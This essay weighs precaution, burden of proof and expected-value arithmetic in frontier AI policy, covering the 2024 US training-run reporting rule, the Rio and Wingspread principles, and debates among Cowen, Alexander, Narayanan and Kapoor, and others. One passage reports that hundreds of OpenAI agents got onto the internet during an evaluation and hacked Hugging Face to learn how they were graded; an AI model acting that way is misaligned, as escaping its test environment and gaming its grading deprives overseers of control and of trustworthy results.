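# Cheap precautions and the burden of proof in AI policy

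## What do precaution and the burden of proof mean?

In public policy, precaution means acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved that the harm will come. The precautionary principle is a family of principles that permit or require such action when a threat is serious. The phrase translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. In the 1970s, German lawmakers banned substances they suspected of damaging the environment while the evidence was still inconclusive, and the idea later spread into treaties and laws on the environment, health and food safety. Part of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, an example given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Regulators disregarded the danger because no link with lung disease had been proven, and by the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

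The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence on a disputed point. The side that bears it loses the point if its evidence falls short. In AI policy, most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People who disagree about how dangerous these models are also tend to disagree about who bears the burden of proof and what a government may do in the meantime.

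### A reporting rule and its opponents

In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that companies notify it of very large training runs, the computing jobs in which an AI model learns from data. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a quarterly email from any company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations within six months, and from anyone acquiring a sufficiently large computing cluster. Officials would then have asked how the company guarded the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what its safety tests had found, for instance on whether the model made biological weapons easier to build. Companies would have had thirty days to answer. The proposal would not have let officials halt a training run. The department expected to hear from between zero and fifteen companies and estimated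 the paperwork at about 5,000 hours a year. With fifteen companies reporting, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's work.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, had argued for a stronger measure of the same kind a year earlier. They wrote that only the developers knew what they were building and how they tested it, so neither the public nor its leaders could judge whether the talk of catastrophe was warning or hype. They wanted a confidential government registry for models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and a law against deploying or using an unregistered one. Their case for registration rested on how little outsiders knew and did not depend on any catastrophe having happened.

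The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked the department to withdraw its rule. It objected to the red tape, the risk to trade secrets and the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It also argued that AI is not an emergency that could warrant such a measure. This last objection comes closest to a claim about the burden of proof, because it implies that the government should not impose even a duty to report without a danger that people can already see. Other critics did not object to the rule's purpose. The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), welcomed the collection of information but called computing power a poor measure of risk, and pointed out that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could file a report. These objections concern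 the rule's design and would apply even if everyone agreed about the danger.

The companies that would have had to report were less alarmed. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, reviewed their public comments and found no leading developer opposed to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic, for example, asked to report twice a year instead of four times. Before the rule was finalised, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Americans for Prosperity (2025), the foundation's sister organisation, called this good news. In 2026 he signed a different order, which set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*.

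Three positions on what uncertainty permits run through this dispute and most others about AI:

- **Harm must be shown first.** Developers may carry on, and owe the government nothing extra, until someone has demonstrated a danger.
- **A credible threat is enough for a cheap measure.** "Cheap" here means that the full cost of the measure, including its side effects and the cost of undoing it, is small beside the harm it might prevent. Hadfield and her co-authors argue in this way.
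- **Safety must be shown first.** A developer may not go ahead until it has made the case that its system is safe. The MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Congress in December 2026, comes near to this: as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it, no advanced model could go on release without approval.

New evidence can change what a person supports without changing which of these positions they hold. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to US Senate leaders that the summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts should have made the catastrophic risk clear, and asked for binding federal standards. Someone who insists on seeing harm before supporting rules can consider that argument without giving up their position, because it amounts to a claim that the proof now exists.

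### Burden, standard and degrees of ignorance

Policy debates often confuse the burden of proof with the standard of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor carries the burden of proof, so the defendant goes free if she brings no evidence. The standard of proof is how strong her evidence must be, which in a criminal court means beyond reasonable doubt. A claimant in a civil court also carries the burden, but usually needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

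What people can prove depends on what they can know, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three conditions. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. A motor insurer with a million customers cannot tell which of them will crash, but it can estimate fairly accurately how many will. Under decision-theoretic uncertainty, which many policy analysts call *deep uncertainty*, people can name the outcomes but have no precise or agreed probabilities for them. For example, people can describe an attack on a power grid with the help of a future AI model, but they cannot calculate its probability from past cases. Under *ignorance*, people do not know all the possible outcomes. The chemists who introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 did not foresee damage to the ozone layer.

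Much of the argument about frontier AI involves deep uncertainty. Staff of a California Assembly committee once described the technology's risks as "for the moment, speculative and remote", but added that the consequences might be catastrophic or even existential. They asked how the legislature should weigh these two considerations.

Anyone who decides under such conditions can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is action against a danger that was not there, as when a virus scanner blocks a harmless program. A *missed warning* is a failure to act against a danger that was there, as when the scanner lets a malicious program through. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. With the same evidence, a regulator who demands stronger proof of harm will raise fewer false alarms but miss more warnings, and reducing both requires better evidence.

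An example with invented figures shows how much the burden and standard of proof together can decide. Suppose that every competent estimate of the chance that a model does serious harm is between 2 and 20 per cent.

| Position | Who carries the burden | What that party must show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm must be shown first | Whoever wants the measure | Harm is more likely than not | No measure |
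| A credible threat is enough for a cheap measure | Whoever wants the measure | Harm has at least a 1 per cent chance, and the measure is cheap | The measure goes ahead |
| Safety must be shown first | The developer | Harm has less than a 1 per cent chance | The developer waits |

Nobody in the table disputes any of the facts about the model. Accepting a credible threat as sufficient lowers the standard of proof but leaves the burden on the advocate of the measure. Only requiring proof of safety shifts the burden to the developer. The choice of position matters less at the extremes. If all the estimates were above 60 per cent, every position would support some action, and if all were below 1 per cent, none would. Between those figures, people can read the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

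### The Rio and Wingspread texts

Writers on precaution usually distinguish a weak version of the principle from a strong one. Under the weak version, uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures. Under the strong version, an activity must stop or wait until its proponent shows that it is safe.

The standard example of the weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In it, states undertake to apply a precautionary approach to the environment "according to their capabilities". The main rule is that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

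Each qualifier narrows the commitment. It does not cover minor harms that people can easily repair, or measures that cost too much for what they achieve. A government that wants to wait may still argue that the measure would not work, that a better one exists, or that the threat is not serious, but not merely that the science is unfinished. The text does not reassign the burden of proof, so on the usual reading those who want the measure still have to make the case for it, with evidence that can fall short of certainty.

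If Principle 15 had applied to the American reporting rule, it would have answered only some of the objections. It would have greatly weakened the claim that AI is not yet an emergency, provided that the threat was credible and the rule was as cheap as the department believed. It would not have answered the worries about trade secrets and legal authority, which have nothing to do with scientific certainty.

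The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) is the standard text for strong versions of the principle. It records a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, to which the Network, an American advocacy organisation, invited 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists. The participants objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what injured them. They agreed that any activity that threatens people's health or the environment calls for "precautionary measures", even if science has not fully established every link between cause and effect. The proponent of the activity, not the public, should then carry the burden of proof. The participants also asked for an open and democratic process that includes the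 people affected and examines every alternative, "including no action".

Unlike Principle 15, the SEHN text does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also calls for action, rather than only ruling out one excuse for inaction, and it shifts the burden of proof. Its wording is still looser than its reputation suggests, because it calls for "measures" without naming any, and a warning label is a measure. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, is blunter, holding that an activity should not proceed where people do not fully understand its possible adverse effects.

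None of these documents was about software, so anyone who invokes Principle 15 or the Wingspread statement in AI policy is arguing by analogy. Principle 15 covers only the environment, while the Wingspread participants asked for a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors".

### Threat, evidence and remedy

The labels "weak" and "strong" are too coarse for most real proposals, because a principle can be demanding in one respect and lenient in another. The economist Alan Randall, whose 2011 book the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, reduced precautionary principles to one sentence with three blanks, which each version of the principle fills in: if there is evidence stronger than *E* that an activity poses a threat graver than *T*, then we should use a remedy more potent than *R*. The threat combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. The evidence reflects how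 much anyone knows about it. Remedies range from monitoring and repair to outright avoidance.

For the American reporting rule, the threat was very grave, the evidence was a plausible mechanism with some early test results, and the remedy was an email and a set of questions. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, addresses the same threat with a much more demanding remedy, so a person might reasonably ask for stronger evidence first. Randall also held that the blanks depend on one another, because a good remedy both protects people and produces evidence about the threat. The more likely a remedy is to produce such evidence, the less evidence anyone should demand before trying it. By that reasoning, a measure that mainly produces information, such as a reporting rule, needs the least proof.

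The philosopher Daniel Steel added two checks on how the blanks may be filled. The first is consistency, which means that a version must not recommend a precaution and also condemn it. For example, a version that forbids anything with a remote chance of catastrophe would forbid frontier AI, but it would also forbid a ban on frontier AI if there were a remote chance that the ban would deprive the world of its defence against a future pandemic. Steel's remedy is to require more evidence until the contradiction goes away. The second check is efficiency, which means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

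The principles also do different jobs, and people can misunderstand each other by assuming the wrong one. Some guide action, such as the philosopher David Resnik's version, which calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. Others use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Still others guide belief, or at least the assumptions that officials work from. When toxicologists know the dose of a chemical that test animals tolerate, they commonly divide it by 100 to set a limit for people, so that 50 milligrams becomes half a milligram. Critics of principles for belief, among them John Harris and Søren Holm, object that giving extra weight to alarming evidence will make our beliefs less accurate over time. One possible answer is that toxicologists act as if the danger began at half a milligram until they know more, without believing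 that it does.

Other principles guide procedure by setting out who must supply evidence, who takes part, or which arguments count. Some philosophers read the United Nations text this way, as a rule that excludes one bad argument but leaves the decision open. The Wingspread statement is also partly procedural, because it demands an open process and reverses the burden of proof.

Much of the disagreement over "the" precautionary principle is about these settings. The physicist Freeman Dyson complained in 2001 that the principle forbids any action with even a remote chance of irreparable damage to the ecology, however great the advantages, and does not allow anyone to balance costs against benefits. That is a fair description of a version that imposes a total ban on very weak evidence, but not of Principle 15, which refers to "cost-effective" measures and so invites that balancing. The same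 confusion can easily arise over AI. A senator could consistently support quarterly reports and vote against licensing, since the two measures require different amounts of evidence. Opposing a requirement as light as sending an email would take a separate argument, on different grounds from the case against licensing.

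## Is uncertainty about a danger a reason to do nothing?

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that because nobody can foresee what the technology will do, nobody should restrict it for fear of one imagined outcome. The economist Tyler Cowen made this case in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), an essay that first appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He was answering people who think AI may well cause human extinction, some of whom want to slow or halt its development.

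### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen argues from history that people can predict the near-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not the later ones. The people who saw the first printed books and the pioneers of fossil fuel had no real idea of the changes that would follow. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks that anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing.

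Cowen then explains why gloomy predictions persuade people anyway. Destruction is easier to describe than a working society with unfamiliar technology, which has countless parts that a forecaster would have to fit together. The longer people reason about a future they know little about, the more pessimistic they become, and they mistake their pessimism for knowledge. Cowen calls this an illusion of predictability, and he is especially wary of arguments with nine parts and their own jargon. His wariness has some basis, because if each of nine steps independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is only about 13 per cent.

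He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He anticipates the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land, and answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. In his view, the decades of slow technological change that most living Americans remember are ending whatever anyone decides, and American dominance may be ending too. The choice is therefore between an unpredictable future with the benefits of AI and an unpredictable future without them, and AI might help against other threats to human survival.

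Cowen supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and has funded some of it, but he objects to restriction. According to the summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. This view puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

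Cowen, though, makes a long-range forecast himself, because he expects AI to do considerably more good than harm. He could answer that a total is sometimes easier to predict than its parts, as a casino can predict its yearly takings without predicting the result of any one spin. But the casino's prediction is based on millions of spins, and there have been only a handful of technologies on the scale of printing.

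### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have literally no idea how it could go" that "it'll be fine". Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent, but he said the reasoning would be bad even if AI never did any harm. He tried three versions of Cowen's argument but could not find a strong one.

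On the first version, things that kill all of humanity are very rare, and without strong evidence we should keep to that low base rate. Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what was about to happen, and no earlier starships from which to calculate a reassuring base rate. For AI, the base rate depends on which past events we compare it to. None of the perhaps hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But Alexander says that about a dozen times in the human line, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one and wiped it out, which suggests a rate near 100 per cent.

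Neither record is good evidence. Australopithecines did not design *Homo habilis*, and a species that gradually evolves into another has not been killed by it. The clean record of inventions is also weaker than it looks, since nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone. Even so, a little doubt about which comparison is right can change the estimate a lot. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event by adding one to the number of past events and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. It gives about a 1 per cent chance that the next invention will be fatal after a hundred harmless ones, and about 93 per cent if the record is twelve displaced species out of twelve. Someone who gave the inventions nine times as much weight as the species would estimate roughly 10 per cent. The weights are arbitrary, but anyone who relies on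 the inventions alone has to explain why the species deserve no weight.

The second version counts outcomes, so if a hundred things could happen and extinction is one of them, its chance is 1 per cent. By this reasoning, we could make ourselves safer from the starship by thinking of more stories about the aliens, such as that they are missionaries or want to buy uranium. The stories are not equally likely or specific, so counting them doesn't give us a probability. Even if every particular future is remote, as Cowen remarks, the chances of many such futures can add up. Fifty separate routes to catastrophe, each with a chance of 0.2 per cent, add up to 10 per cent if no two can happen together. His suspicion of long arguments still holds for any single route, but a weak argument for one route does not rule out the others.

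On the third version, an unproved danger counts as no danger. Alexander's example is the early response to the coronavirus. Doctors found no study of whether it spread between people, announced that there was no evidence that it did, and resisted quarantine. Failing to find evidence is informative only if the search would probably have found some had the danger been real, and no one had yet done the research. A court may treat an unproved accusation as false when it gives its verdict, but that is a rule for acting. A juror who votes to acquit may still think the defendant probably did it.

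Alexander then goes too far in the other direction. He says that anyone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and he illustrates this with the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?". But the result depends on how we divide the possibilities. The rule gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone if the only options are yes and no, but equal shares give 25 per cent if the options are that AI will kill everyone, leave people worse off, change little or leave them better off, although we have learned nothing new. Alexander found the same fault in counting stories about aliens. Still, an estimate of 1 per cent needs a supporting case as much as an estimate of 50 per cent does, and ignorance alone supports neither.

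Cowen's answer about the aeroplane is the best part of his essay, and none of the three versions captures it. If standing still is impossible, then the results of restraint are uncertain too, and "when in doubt, stop" is no longer obviously the cautious rule. This is a strong argument against a halt but a much weaker one against smaller measures, because a passenger who has to fly can still ask someone to check the engines. Alignment research, which Cowen supports, is one such measure, and the American proposal that developers report their largest training runs was another.

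### Unreliable numbers and low numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their blog, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that nobody has an estimate of the probability of extinction that is reliable enough to justify a law. Their argument doesn't depend on that probability being low.

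They say a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to point to similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superhuman AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. No comparable theory covers AI companies and governments. That leaves the third, personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI a 3 per cent chance by 2100, while the median among people with a record of accurate forecasting was 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

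We could not tell whom to believe from a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Even so, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence from their scores under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

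They also argue that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who want restrictions must therefore justify their probabilities, while those who oppose them need not offer their own. This is a claim about the burden of proof, and it could be right even if the danger turned out to be large.

An unreliable estimate of a risk does not show that the risk is low, though it is easy to confuse the two. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we should dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores and that extinction is a distraction from harms we can already observe. Dismissing those forecasts would still leave open how likely extinction is. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) says that when other philosophers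 dismiss AI risk, he often cannot tell whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it is not. The first view is a claim about the size of the risk, and an unreliable estimate cannot establish it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) separates evidence against a catastrophe from ignorance about it. He replaces the single probability with three numbers that add up to one: support for catastrophe, support for its absence, and ignorance. An expert who has weighed everything and settles on 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance would state a probability of 25 per cent. So would an expert with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, because the little she knows also splits one to three. Only the first expert has good grounds to think catastrophe unlikely. The second can hardly rule anything out, so her best next step is to find out more.

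Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the published numbers are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. That is a separate argument and needs its own evidence. They say there are also reasons for underestimates, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out because they think the burden of proof lies with the advocates of restriction.

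The argument that AI risk estimates lack foundations weakens a policy only to the extent that the policy relies on them. A halt to AI development might look essential if the risk is 10 per cent and absurd if it is 0.01 per cent, so it is hard to defend by quoting an estimate. Protection for whistleblowers is worth having at either figure, because it also exposes fraud and ordinary negligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, repeats the argument about estimates and lists measures that they would support however AI develops. These include reporting of harmful incidents, early-warning systems, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, and more money for research on risks. The essay rejects licences to build powerful models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

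Their test is stricter than it first appears. In 2024 they asked for policies that are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". Fire insurance would fail that test, because it is wasted money if the house is certain not to burn. Some cheap precautions that a credible threat would justify would fail too. In 2025 they proposed a milder test, asking for measures that stay helpful, "or at least not harmful", if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

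In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals disastrously at odds with human ones, a *speculative* risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The comparison does not favour complacency, because astronomers treated the 2 per cent as a reason to keep measuring, and the measurements resolved the question.

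They have since become more specific about which measures need strong justification. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they list three features of an "extraordinary" intervention: it restricts people because of anticipated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argue that a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has. They place voluntary testing before release fairly low on this scale. The American reporting rule would probably have been low on it too, since it asked companies for information without restricting their research. Its legal basis would have counted most against it, because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which the two writers mention as a tool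 of unilateral presidential action.

Several incidents followed that summer. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, presented their reading as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still favoured a broad range of defences centred on society's capacity to absorb shocks. The incidents make it harder to say that there is no evidence of agents escaping control, but they do not make estimates of the probability of extinction any more reliable, because a break-in at a company is weak evidence about whether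 humanity will die out.

### Steel's veto on one argument

Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle includes tests of consistency and efficiency, but its more basic rule is what he calls the Meta-Precautionary Principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, under which a government facing a serious threat to the environment may not give uncertainty as its reason for doing nothing. It is "meta" because it limits which decision rules a government may use and does not choose among policies. For example, it does not settle whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water. It only rules out decision rules that would prevent the government from acting whenever the science is incomplete.

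Like Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the rule forbids only one argument for doing nothing. A minister may not say "we do not know whether this model is dangerous, so we will do nothing", but she may still object that a proposed test would be very expensive and detect little. She would then have to consider cheaper tests.

Critics call this trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. One reply is that institutions can impose such a demand even if nobody defends it. Neil Manson's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions President Reagan's 1981 order that new federal regulations must first pass a cost-benefit analysis. If an agency may act only when it can show that expected benefits exceed expected costs, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can supply a credible probability of an AI catastrophe, then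 the agency can never show the benefit of guarding against one, however cheap the safeguard. For this reason, Steel's principle rules out relying on cost-benefit analysis alone. The principle does not count against Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they respond to uncertainty by choosing different measures.

Steel also argues from history that environmental policy has seen many long and damaging delays but few rushes into seriously harmful regulation. Whether this carries over to AI is an open question. Boyer (2019), in a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the record supports precaution only against health and environmental catastrophes with a plausible mechanism. Manson worries that Steel counts the same harm two or three times, because Steel wants caution in the science, in the choice of decision rule and in the rule itself. If three offices in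 turn each doubled an estimate to be safe, a 1 per cent risk would be reported to the minister as 8 per cent. A government can adopt Steel's veto without this padding and keep its estimates as accurate as it can.

### A low bar for attention

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously, much as an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. His chief example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the risk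 at about 1 in 100.

Price was responding to a 2023 Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which argued that talk of all-powerful AI fuels competition between nations, attracts investment, weakens arguments for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. It also called stories about existential risk "fearmongering". Price replied that leading researchers shared the concern, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty that such high stakes require. He is right that the editorial's objections do not bear on whether the danger is real, since they concern only the effects of talking about it. Attention to the danger does have harmful effects, but they would have to be weighed against the danger itself, which an editor cannot do after setting it aside.

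A risk that deserves attention does not necessarily justify action, though, and Price's article does not always distinguish the two. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Nobody could show that either a frontier model or a worldwide ban on such models meets that limit, so it would fail Steel's consistency test as a rule for action. Lowering the probability required for attention in strict proportion to the damage would be even worse. If a 1 in 100 chance of seven deaths deserves attention, then a threat to eight billion people would deserve it at about 1 in 114 billion, and no one can tell such a chance from zero.

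This difficulty is easy to miss in the *Challenger* case because the remedy was so modest. The engineers understood how cold affected the seals, and NASA could have waited for warmer weather. Acting on their advice would have cost little more than listening to it. With frontier AI, officials can still listen at little expense by asking developers for test results, paying for research and hearing out people who disagree. Halting development would be vastly more expensive, so it needs a correspondingly stronger case.

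### Steps that nobody can take back

Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument when they cite uncertainty against measures that are both expensive and hard to reverse. If a government set up a permanent licensing system for AI research and the danger turned out to be imaginary, years of useful work would have been lost, and the government might not give up its new powers.

Developers can take irreversible steps too. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they cautiously recommend them for now and ask policymakers to be ready to change course, though that would affect only models not yet released. They also wrote in 2024 that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their blog (then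 called AI Snake Oil), asked how they could be confident of that if the future is so hard to forecast. His question also applies to Cowen's advice to proceed with AI, and to any developer who says racing ahead is safe because nobody has shown otherwise.

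## How likely must a harm be before a cheap measure pays?

A halt to AI development needs a stronger case than a request for test results, and simple arithmetic shows how much stronger. Suppose that a disaster would cost L if it happened, that its probability is p, and that a measure would remove a fraction r of the danger by making the disaster less likely or less severe. On average, the measure saves p × r × L. If C is its full cost, the measure pays when

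p × r × L > C, which is the same as p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, above which the measure is worth its cost. Advocates of a measure can easily underestimate C.

Take a testing programme that costs $50 million and removes 5 per cent of the risk of a $100 billion disaster. Five per cent of $100 billion is $5 billion, and $50 million is 1 per cent of that, so the threshold is 1 per cent. Two people who put the chance of disaster at 2 and 20 per cent disagree by a factor of ten, but both should support the programme. The threshold moves a great deal, though, when the cost or the effectiveness changes:

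| Cost of the measure | Share of the risk it removes | Threshold for a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 50% | 0.1% |
| $50 million | 5% | 1% |
| $50 million | 0.5% | 10% |
| $50 million | 0.05% | 100% |
| $5 million | 5% | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 5% | 10% |

Doubt about whether the remedy works therefore matters as much as doubt about the danger. A sceptic who accepts a 5 per cent chance of disaster can still reject the programme if she thinks it would remove 0.5 per cent of the risk rather than 5 per cent. In the fourth row, the measure would break even only if the disaster were certain.

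The size of the harm can be just as uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it came at all, would come by 2031. Together, these suggest a probability of about 15 per cent by 2031. At that probability, a $50 million measure against a $100 billion disaster would pay for itself if it removed only a third of 1 per cent of the risk. But an accident that killed 50 people would also count. At $10 million a life, a figure American agencies commonly use, the loss would be $500 million. Even if that accident were certain, a $50 million measure that removed 5 per cent of the risk would save only $25 million, half its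 cost.

### Expected value and assuming the worst

The formula compares averages, or expected values, and so conflicts with the popular idea that officials should assume the worst until someone proves otherwise. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, the essayist Brian Tomasik criticises that idea by imagining two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. The first looks very likely to cause cancer, and the second shows no sign of it. An official who assumes the worst has to treat both as carcinogens and spend as much on controlling one as the other. Tomasik would prefer her to use rough probabilities, such as 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second. These numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but less so than assuming that both are 1.

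His other example is a new chemical for bleaching paper. It would replace chlorine, which produces dioxin, a very potent carcinogen. The new chemical's by-products are probably less harmful than dioxin, but nobody has studied them, so someone who assumes the worst has no reason to switch.

Tomasik thinks waiting until harm is proved is just as short-sighted. He also thinks that expected values favour a great deal of caution about unprecedented technologies. If such a technology works, people can use it for billions of years, so a delay loses relatively little of the benefit, but if it goes wrong, the damage may be permanent. However, he adds that careful developers may have to keep pace with careless ones, though he would prefer an agreement in the style of arms control.

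Tomasik's case for going slowly depends on how much weight we give the distant future. Delay hurts someone whose illness could be cured by a new technology if it arrived in five years, but not if it took ten. A government that counts mainly people now alive will therefore consider delay more harmful than Tomasik does, and will require a higher probability of harm before it slows a technology down.

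### Whether the remedy works

A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, applies the same arithmetic to a pause in frontier research. Its author puts the risk of ruin at 70 per cent, but argues that a pause could be right even at 5 per cent. On this argument, a five-year pause that cut the risk to 4 per cent would be justified despite the preventable deaths in the meantime. The author's main question is therefore whether a pause would reduce the risk, and critics who demand a risk above 50 per cent are applying the wrong test. One reader replied that campaigns against GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 might all fail without a disaster following, which would discredit the idea of pausing before a dangerous model arrived. C should include this possible harm from acting too early.

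Nobody has measured how much a given delay would improve safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. A regulator promises to keep the monthly danger of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay development by no more than twelve months, so that a rival cannot catch up. In Gan's scenario, the danger from the final model without protection would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, that would take 17.2 months if the company used all its computing power for safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months for all the company's work. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

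The scenario puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75 per cent, so a low p is not the problem. Gan based the scenario's numbers on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements. But the main result would hold with different numbers, because a regulator who guarantees both safety and speed is relying on some minimum value of r.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reaches a similar result for public spending. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States' yearly output per person. In the paper's central case, the country should spend 15.8 per cent of its output every year for a decade to reduce a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

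Yet the best amount to spend can fall to zero if the assumptions change. Jones shows that spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness, multiplied by what people would pay to remove the removable part of the risk, is more than 1. In the central case, spending one year's output would remove half of that part, so ten years give an effectiveness of about 5. People would pay 0.6 of a year's output, so the product is 3. If the spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3. In either case, the country should spend nothing.

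Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best budget was zero in about a third of the runs, but the average was 8.1 per cent of output, with no weight on future generations. That average is only a rough guide to what a country should spend, because each run finds the best budget for a country that knows its own risk and how well its spending works. A real country has to choose one budget without knowing either.

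### What a test is worth

When p or r is uncertain, it may be better to learn more before acting. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision's outcome from learning something first.

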